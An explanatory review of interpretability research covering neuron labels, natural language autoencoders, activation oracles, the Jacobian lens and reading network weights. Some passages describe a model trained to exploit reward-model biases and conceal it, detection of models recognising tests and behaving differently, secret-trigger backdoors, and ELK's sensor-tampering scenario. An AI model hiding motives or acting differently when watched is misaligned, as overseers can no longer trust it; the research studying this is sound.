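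He estimates that another 7% of poles have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these numbers are rough because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He included an overall score only because early readers wanted one.

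Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed on 10 November with the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They define their claims more carefully: few neurons matter on any given token, short descriptions can cover what those neurons do, and the descriptions predict when the neurons will be active. They also compare neurons with random directions. To test the first claim, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that process a given token and set the others to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

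That test used a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, extended it to 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model needs if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises about twentyfold. A person who wants to follow one prediction therefore has more neurons to look at in a larger model.

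Other researchers had independently returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's behavior takes no more neurons than it takes sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. They also revisited questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state.

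Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic, suggest in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons had looked confusing because earlier work mostly studied what activates them. They instead studied what a neuron adds to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

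In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is narrower than it may seem, because a neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector, so its output can stay consistent while its inputs have little in common, and "John" is hardly one concept in the two examples. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. If this holds up, a fact about the Eiffel Tower may be spread over many neurons and still be partly readable, which is more hopeful than Nanda and colleagues' conclusion about athletes.

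Superposition still holds as a matter of geometry. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that write into a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their outgoing vectors would have to overlap even if every neuron had a single perfect meaning. Cammarata disputes a different claim, that networks put unrelated things into the same neuron to save space.

### The objections

OpenAI employees were among the most enthusiastic readers, and one thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI also had a business interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company had been discussing buying or partnering with Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works.

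Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

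Nanda's more important objection, as the Hindustan Times reports it, is that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. This would apply even if the figures were right. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world, and accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan.

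A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a behavior depends on 100 neuron poles and researchers understand 97% of all poles. If the gaps are spread at random, the chance that they understand all 100 is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. Understanding 97 of the 100 may be enough for many purposes, such as seeing how a model closes a quotation, but it isn't enough to rule out that the model is doing anything else.

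Cammarata has an answer, though he calls this part highly speculative. He thinks that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, where every word filled in limits what the others can be. The analogy assumes that the words already filled in are correct. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. Cammarata says he no longer thinks of a neuron as a noun such as "car". In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares it to control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. On that view, a list of labels can't be the whole explanation, and the next thing to study is the combinations that worry Nanda.

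Neurons already work fairly well in practice. In Part 2 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on examples. For steering the model, they worked about as well as trained methods. Sparse autoencoders performed similarly but require training.

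### A label or a story

People are good at finding something in common among unrelated things. Hyperdimensional, in a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and proposes that all of them come from Italy. The example is meant to show that a jumble can have a hidden order. It shows equally well how easily people can come up with one, since someone with enough patience could probably link the same items to another country.

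Cammarata reports a real case that looks similar. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found words with "pr". This explanation is better than the Italian one because "pr" was the label before he decoded anything, and the decoding could have produced other letters. Without the context from decoding the addresses and getting the Bengali translated, the neuron would have been classified as polysemantic.

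Researchers should therefore first write a label down, then test it, preferably on examples that someone else has chosen. "Cats or cars" and "V shapes" fit the original pictures of 4e:55 equally well, but only "V shapes" predicts a response to pool tables, and only "cats or cars" predicts a response to cars with rounded fronts. After the revision of 30 October, it is also possible that the neuron responds to V shapes, and somewhat more strongly when they belong to a cat. Testing it on pictures of cats with rounded outlines would help decide between these explanations.

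The choice of pictures matters because researchers tend to test the ideas they already have. Neuroscientists who study animals have the same problem. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang says it is a trap to call a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat. She and Carlos Ponce instead use an image generator and change the pictures according to the cell's responses. This is far easier with an artificial neuron, because it never tires and every response is recorded.

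A neuron's label should also be compared with labels for random directions and for an untrained network. If the same procedure produces equally convincing labels for those, it measures the ingenuity of whoever writes the labels. Tigges and colleagues use random directions for this reason. They also test descriptions in several ways, for instance by having a model write new text that should activate the neuron. Anyone reporting such results should decide beforehand how weak an activation still counts, because a description of the strongest 1% of activations may be accurate and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

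Retraining a network from different random starting weights can test whether its neurons combine things at random, without relying on anyone's judgment about labels. Random combinations should differ from one trained network to the next, whereas cats and pointed cars should keep being paired if they share something the network uses.

Finally, a label should let people predict what will happen when someone interferes with the neuron. If a neuron adds "John", switching it off should make the model less likely to correctly name the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program, but should have little effect on whether it names Luke as the author of the third Gospel.

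## Turning a model's activations into English

Labeling a neuron takes a lot of work, and the label covers only one number out of thousands. It would be much quicker to give a language model the whole activation vector and have it describe the contents in English. A model trained to do this is called a verbalizer. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions, so it is unclear what to train the verbalizer on or how to check what it writes.

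In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that doesn't require known correct answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts from the idea that a good description of a vector should contain enough information for another model to rebuild the vector.

### From vector to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study. They work on one residual vector $h$ at a time, taken from a fixed layer $\ell$, usually about two thirds of the way through the target.

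1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its embedding with $h$, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the text $z$. It has just the first $\ell$ layers of the target. It processes the text, takes the vector at the last token and applies a learned linear map to get $\hat h$, its estimate of $h$.
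3. The error is the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make this error smaller. It also adjusts the verbalizer, by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with small errors become more likely.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average vector $\bar h$:

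$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are only two vectors, $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(0, 1)$ for the Brandenburg Gate. Guessing their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor returns $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, the squared error is 0.18 for each, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is $1 - 0.18/0.5 = 0.64$. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

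### Why the text is English

The error can be low even when the text is unreadable or false. In the two-landmark example, the verbalizer could write "seven" for the tower and "blue" for the gate, and a reconstructor that had learned this code could rebuild both vectors perfectly. The verbalizer could also swap the names, writing "Brandenburg Gate" for the tower and "Eiffel Tower" for the gate, and the score would be just as good.

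The verbalizer writes in English because of how its training starts. An untrained verbalizer has never been given a vector from a middle layer in place of a word, and it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut off snippets of text at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the target's vector at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from the list. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The rest of the training used reinforcement learning, with a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its starting point.

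In early experiments without this preparation, some runs ended up producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The finished verbalizers still write in the style of the lists, in short paragraphs with topic headings. They may also have inherited Opus 4.5's assumptions about what goes on inside a language model. The researchers acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

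A readable description could still contain a hidden code, for instance in its word order. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the writing grew steadily worse during training, and the researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

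### Rabbits, Russian and a hidden motive

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the vector at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times.

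To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

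Perhaps adding anything related to mice makes a model say "mouse", whether or not it plans its rhymes. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit did not mention any particular number. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

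The most useful descriptions pointed to something the researchers could check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne." The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

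They also tested whether the method could help expose a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without searching the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

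### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizers often made false claims about the input text, and that how often they did so stayed roughly the same throughout training. For example, one description falsely stated that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's general topic were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that appeared at several neighboring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether any single claim was true.

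These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the target infers or intends are harder to check, and they are the main reason to use a verbalizer. For example, researchers want to know whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 tokens and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They counted 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its output.

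The rate at which the descriptions mentioned an evaluation fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if it measures whether the model recognizes a test. But in a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model did in its own output. The researchers therefore use the rate only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

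Computing time and the volume of text also limit how much anyone can read. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. At 500 tokens per description, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text.

### Asking a vector a question

A researcher who already knows what to look for may prefer to ask a question directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations. An oracle is a copy of the target model with further training. Its prompt might consist of a layer number, three question marks and "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each question mark, the researchers take a vector from the target, scale it to the length of the oracle's own vector at that position, and add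 it to that vector.

They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target had received an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about that instruction from the activations. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a movie review was positive. In the third, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. This third kind requires no labeling and works with any text. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion weights took 90 processor-hours. The reinforcement learning for Gemma's autoencoder took about 576 processor-hours, although Gemma is less than half the size of that model.

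Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. They matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of four tasks.

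An oracle answers even when it has little information, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. A question can also suggest its own answer. "Yes" is an easy guess when the question is whether a model represents the user as Russian, so an unprompted mention of Russian in a description is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording moved scores by up to ten percentage points. One of these oracles responded to a query about bypassing electronic locks with a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

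*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague and invented answers among the main problems, and tries to reduce them by using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once. The choice of target model also matters. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles trained in the same way on activations from either an ordinary model or one with a secret word, and describes blind spots for particular concepts.

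### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training a second language model. They calculated how a small change in the residual vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. The matrix of these effects is a Jacobian, and they averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

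$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding scores every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of derivative to get from a landmark to its city, but they averaged over a few examples of one relation rather than over all kinds of text, as the J-lens does.

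Each token has its own direction in activation space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

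This small part has a large effect on the model's answers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that require two facts in a row, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

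In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how much a part of the vector affects the answer. An autoencoder with an FVE of 0.7 may or may not have captured all of the part that the model reasons with.

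The J-space leaves out much of what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language outside the J-space.

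They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions that require two facts fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. It did better on math problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it then didn't have to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

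According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. The experiments only partly support this. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the altered Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5, so it isn't clear whether a model needs the J-space to recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

The J-lens takes little compute, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Because the lens only multiplies matrices, it can't produce a made-up explanation, as a verbalizer can. But its output is a list of single tokens. "Prompt injection", the term for text planted to hijack a model, appears as two words, and a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. In the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and even in the middle layers some make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee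 and colleagues suspect that the J-space only approximates the representations that the model reasons with.

### A translator or a simulator

More training on questions with correct answers may not be enough to make verbalizers reliable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally even though its predicted picture doesn't show it.

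To extract this information, one could train a reporter to read the model's internal state and answer questions about it. People would supply the correct answers in situations they understand. Suppose the cameras guard a diamond, and the question is whether it is still there. The reporter could learn to translate the model's internal state into an answer, or it could learn to work out what the cameras show and say what a person watching would believe.

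| What happens | Translator | Simulator of a human viewer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | Yes |

If training covers only the first two situations, both reporters get a perfect score. If the third is added and the people who label it see only the photograph, they will mark "yes" as correct, and training will then favor the simulator.

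The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to tell the reporters apart by rewarding those whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. But a reporter that simulates a person can also earn this reward, by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the picture. Its answers then vary but contain none of the model's knowledge. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the internal state, this method is simpler too, and training may favor it.

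Activation Oracles face a version of this problem. The researchers know the answers to the training questions because they can work them out from text. An oracle could learn to translate what the target has inferred, or it could learn to recover the text from the activations and work out the answer itself. Both strategies can produce the same correct answers in training.

Natural language autoencoders seem better protected, since nobody grades the descriptions for plausibility after the preparation stage, but the verbalizer can take a different shortcut by quoting the original passage. The reconstructor is built from the target's lower layers, so it can process the quotation and arrive at nearly the same vector. The description would then score well without showing how the target interpreted the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation, though the verbalizer cannot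 copy the longer texts in the training data in full, because they don't fit into 500 tokens. The preparation stage also teaches the verbalizer to produce what Opus 4.5 would infer from the text, which is close to what a simulator does. Later training corrects this only to the extent that a more accurate description also makes the vector easier to rebuild.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

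In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalizers reveal anything that someone could not learn from the input text alone. They used six kinds of facts from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In the main tests, the verbalizer was built from the same model whose activations it described.

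Researchers compared two ways of reading activations. The first was a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them, a forerunner of Activation Oracles. The second was Patchscopes, which inserts an activation vector into an unmodified copy of the model. As a control, they gave the ordinary model the input text and the question, with no activations.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
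|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer, from activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model, from the text alone | 64% | 68% |

In a second control, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from the activations it produced. They gave the recovered text to ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64% over the six kinds of facts. The activations therefore contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to recover the question's subject and then answer from its own knowledge.

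These results show that the older evaluations don't identify where an answer comes from. The verbalizer may still have used the target's knowledge. When both models know that Japan's currency is the yen, the verbalizer would give the same answer whether it faithfully translated the target's activations or relied on its own memory.

A test can separate them only if the verbalizer and its target store different knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore also used targets trained on invented people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the verbalizers did slightly better than chance on this test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues found that when a verbalizer had knowledge the target lacked, the verbalizer made up answers from that knowledge.

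The original data were not public, so Karvonen and colleagues replied with a new version of the test. They invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food, and trained copies of several models on 500 texts about each person. They took activations from prompts such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked an oracle for the person's favorite food. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, so its own weights contained no information about what Maria Silva likes.

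The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly. The oracles must have read some of the information from the activations. But the open-model oracles are of little use for looking up a fact, because they are wrong six times out of seven and don't indicate which answers are guesses. This may be partly because the facts were not firmly present in the target models' activations at the person's name. The target models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

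The hidden-motive experiment with natural language autoencoders lacks this safeguard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the verbalizer as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights had also been trained on the documents about the Oxford study. When the verbalizer named the study, it may have added information from its own weights. This makes little difference to an auditor who wants to discover the motive, but it weakens the evidence that the activation contained the motive.

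One result suggests that the activation did contribute. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If all the autoencoders started from the same weights, as seems likely, the verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain the difference. A stricter test would start the verbalizer from a version of Haiku that had never seen the documents. This should be feasible, because the researchers report that their autoencoders seem to work across versions of the same model.

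The same doubt applies to measurements of whether a model recognizes a test. A verbalizer built from Claude can recognize a typical safety test as well as the target can. If it recovers enough of the prompt, it may write "safety evaluation" even though the target has not recognized the test. When the researchers added a vector associated with being tested to the target's activations, the descriptions mentioned evaluations more often. This shows that the verbalizer can detect such a vector, but it doesn't rule out that the verbalizer sometimes supplies the idea itself.

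### What stays in the weights

Verbalizers, oracles and the J-lens mainly read activations, so they show only what a model computes for a given input. Surveying everything the model knows would require a prompt for every subject, as in attempts to extract a knowledge base by asking questions, and the survey would miss whatever the prompts left out.

Even with the right prompt, a verbalizer may not be able to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models trained to misbehave when given a secret trigger. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

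The J-lens also works on weights. For example, when applied to a neuron's outgoing weights, it lists the words that the neuron promotes, but it doesn't show which inputs activate the neuron. A verbalizer's description of the vector at "Tower" may well mention Paris, but it doesn't show which weights added Paris to the vector.

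## GPT-6 Astra reads raw weights

Verbalizers and activation oracles need a prompt and a running model. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, claiming that a language model can also work on the weights directly. They showed the weights of small networks, as text, to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The Hindustan Times reports that Astra worked out from numbers such as −0.180 and 0.191 that one of the networks played Pong.

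*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), summarizing the MIT post, describes weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights. The model is guided by a description in ordinary language instead of by an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts weights during training). The term covers three skills: reading (saying what a network does), editing (changing some of its weights), and writing (filling in all the weights of an empty network).

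### What Astra had to work with

In most of the experiments, Astra had more information than the weights alone. The post's subtitle suggests otherwise, with its claim that language models can "natively" read and write weights. In this table, a forward pass is one run of a network on an input.

| Experiment | What Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read: which game does a network play? | Weights and labels for the inputs, no tools | Correct for Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway |
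| Read: which shape does an image generator draw? | Weights | Correct |
| Read: in which language was a tiny transformer's training text? | Weights and Python | Correct |
| Read: which of two language models flatters its user? | Weights and Python, later also attention patterns | Failed until it had the attention patterns |
| Edit: repair a controller for a simulated car | Weights and a description of the task, one reply | Repaired by changing 3.5% of the weights |
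| Edit: improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at math | Weights, Python, forward passes, practice problems | Test score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Write: play three miniature Atari games | Each game's source code, no tools, one reply | Working networks |
| Write: play Go on a small board | The rules and at most 50 forward passes | A working network |

Matthew Honnibal, a critic of the post, counts only three experiments that used raw weights alone and notes that every experiment on a language model used Python. The flattery test matters most for judging whether Astra can read weights. Astra succeeded in it only by using attention patterns, which don't exist until a model runs and which the weight file doesn't show directly.

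Takehi and colleagues ran most conditions only once. But they published their full logs, prompts and edited networks (Root.cz, *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*), so others could check the work quickly. The most thorough check came from the Alan Turing Institute. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's three-day project, which began the day after the post appeared.

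### Naming a game from its weights

Goworek and colleagues showed the four game networks to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading public model at the time, three times each. Each model named the right game all 12 times, which is a strong result but covers only four networks. The researchers then shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which scatters every neuron's weights and stops the network from working. Both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their earlier answers had depended on how the weights were arranged, not on guesses about which games researchers like to use.

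The input labels explain much of this success. Each network takes in a 10 × 10 grid with several channels, and the prompt lists what each channel shows, such as the player or moving objects. Although the hidden neurons can come in any order, each input always stands for the same cell and the same kind of object. It connects to the first layer through 32 weights. If an input is never active during training, training doesn't adjust its weights, so they keep their small starting values. In Breakout, the player's paddle moves only along the bottom row, so in the player's channel only the weights for the bottom row grow.

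A person can see this too. Sean Goedecke, another critic, used a few lines of code to plot the combined size of the weights leaving each cell. The heatmap shows the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man.

To test whether Astra could read more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games and asked Astra about each network three times. In one game, Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes and the player whacks them by standing still on the right cell. Astra found the three-by-three grid of holes and named the game every time. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the whacking action as one to avoid.

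In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls toward a spaceship, which fires at it from the bottom row. Astra correctly described a player who moves down past moving hazards to a moving target. It never identified the target as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. The third game is a shooter whose player never leaves the middle row, and the actions "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run, Astra identified strong weights for these actions although the player never moves up or down, and inferred that they must fire at something. In the other two runs, it misidentified the targets as things to catch.

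Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights. A game-playing network only computes which action to choose. The game determines what that action does to a mole, so a reader of the weights has to infer the effect from the situations in which the network chooses the action.

### Renumbering the classes

Astra's repeated answer of "Frogger" suggests that some of its descriptions came from games it already knew. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this possibility with a different model and different networks. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights as text. Claude had no tools and was not told the class names.

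Two of these networks had learned CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs in ten classes. By convention, the classes come in the order airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck, with numbers from 0 to 9. Opus recognized CIFAR-10 both times, with 90% and 92% confidence, and based its answer partly on a real pattern in the last layer. That layer computes a score for each class $k$ from the activations $h_j$ of the neurons before it:

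$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} h_j$$

For seven of those neurons, the weights $w_{jk}$ had one sign for outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the opposite sign for the other six. In the usual class order, those four outputs are the vehicles and the rest are the animals.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network, moving each class's weights and bias to a new position. The network still computes the same ten scores, only in a different order. Once the labels were in the new order too, its accuracy was 82.37%, the same as before. The vehicles were now in places where animals normally are:

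| Output | What it really detects | Class in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Opus found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, which it could only have learned from the weights. It then concluded that the groups matched the usual class order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, including automobile and truck, which it read as deer and horse. It noticed that its supposed cat and dog outputs opposed each other and counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10, but it never considered that the order might have changed.

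The last layer contains relations, such as which outputs respond to similar things, but not the word "truck". The network as a whole does connect output 7 with trucks, because photographs of trucks produce a high score there. To find that connection, a reader would have to follow the effect of the pixels through every layer, or run the network on photographs, and would also need to know what a truck looks like. Opus reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle. The names it gave the outputs came from what it remembered about CIFAR-10. In another run, on the original network, it wrote, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

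The names Opus remembered misled it more when the pictures were less famous. A network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had a feature that responded to green, most strongly to trees, and raised the score of the tree class. Opus found the feature and its connection to that output, but it mistook the pictures for CIFAR-10 animals and labeled the output "frog". It was 70% confident that the images were photographs of animals.

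Opus was much better at calculations that need only a few numbers. For some networks that Ahmed had stopped after three training steps, it correctly inferred that training had lasted about three steps. It used a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step. If the new measurements are close to zero, the average after three steps is about $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and Opus found values near this in the file.

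These results don't show that language models can't trace a network's computation. Ahmed ran the renumbering test once and most of the others once or twice, and he tested Opus, not Astra. Following 125,000 weights in a single reply without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The prompt for the renumbering test also asked for the name of a well-known dataset if the weights resembled one, which encourages a reader to look for a familiar answer. But the test does show why correctly naming a famous dataset is weak evidence of understanding, because before the renumbering, a grader would have given Opus full marks for names it had not read from the weights.

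### Writing a network by hand

Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be in one of ten columns, numbered 0 to 9, and a network has one input for each possible position. A person who knows the game can write the rule "move toward the ball" directly as the weights of two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's weights are 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900 for the ball's columns, and the negatives of these for the paddle's. If the ball is in column 7 and the paddle in column 4, this neuron computes 700 − 400 = 300, and its outgoing weight pushes the paddle right. The second neuron has the opposite weights and is there to push the paddle left when the ball is on that side. Here it computes −300, which ReLU turns into zero, so it has no effect.

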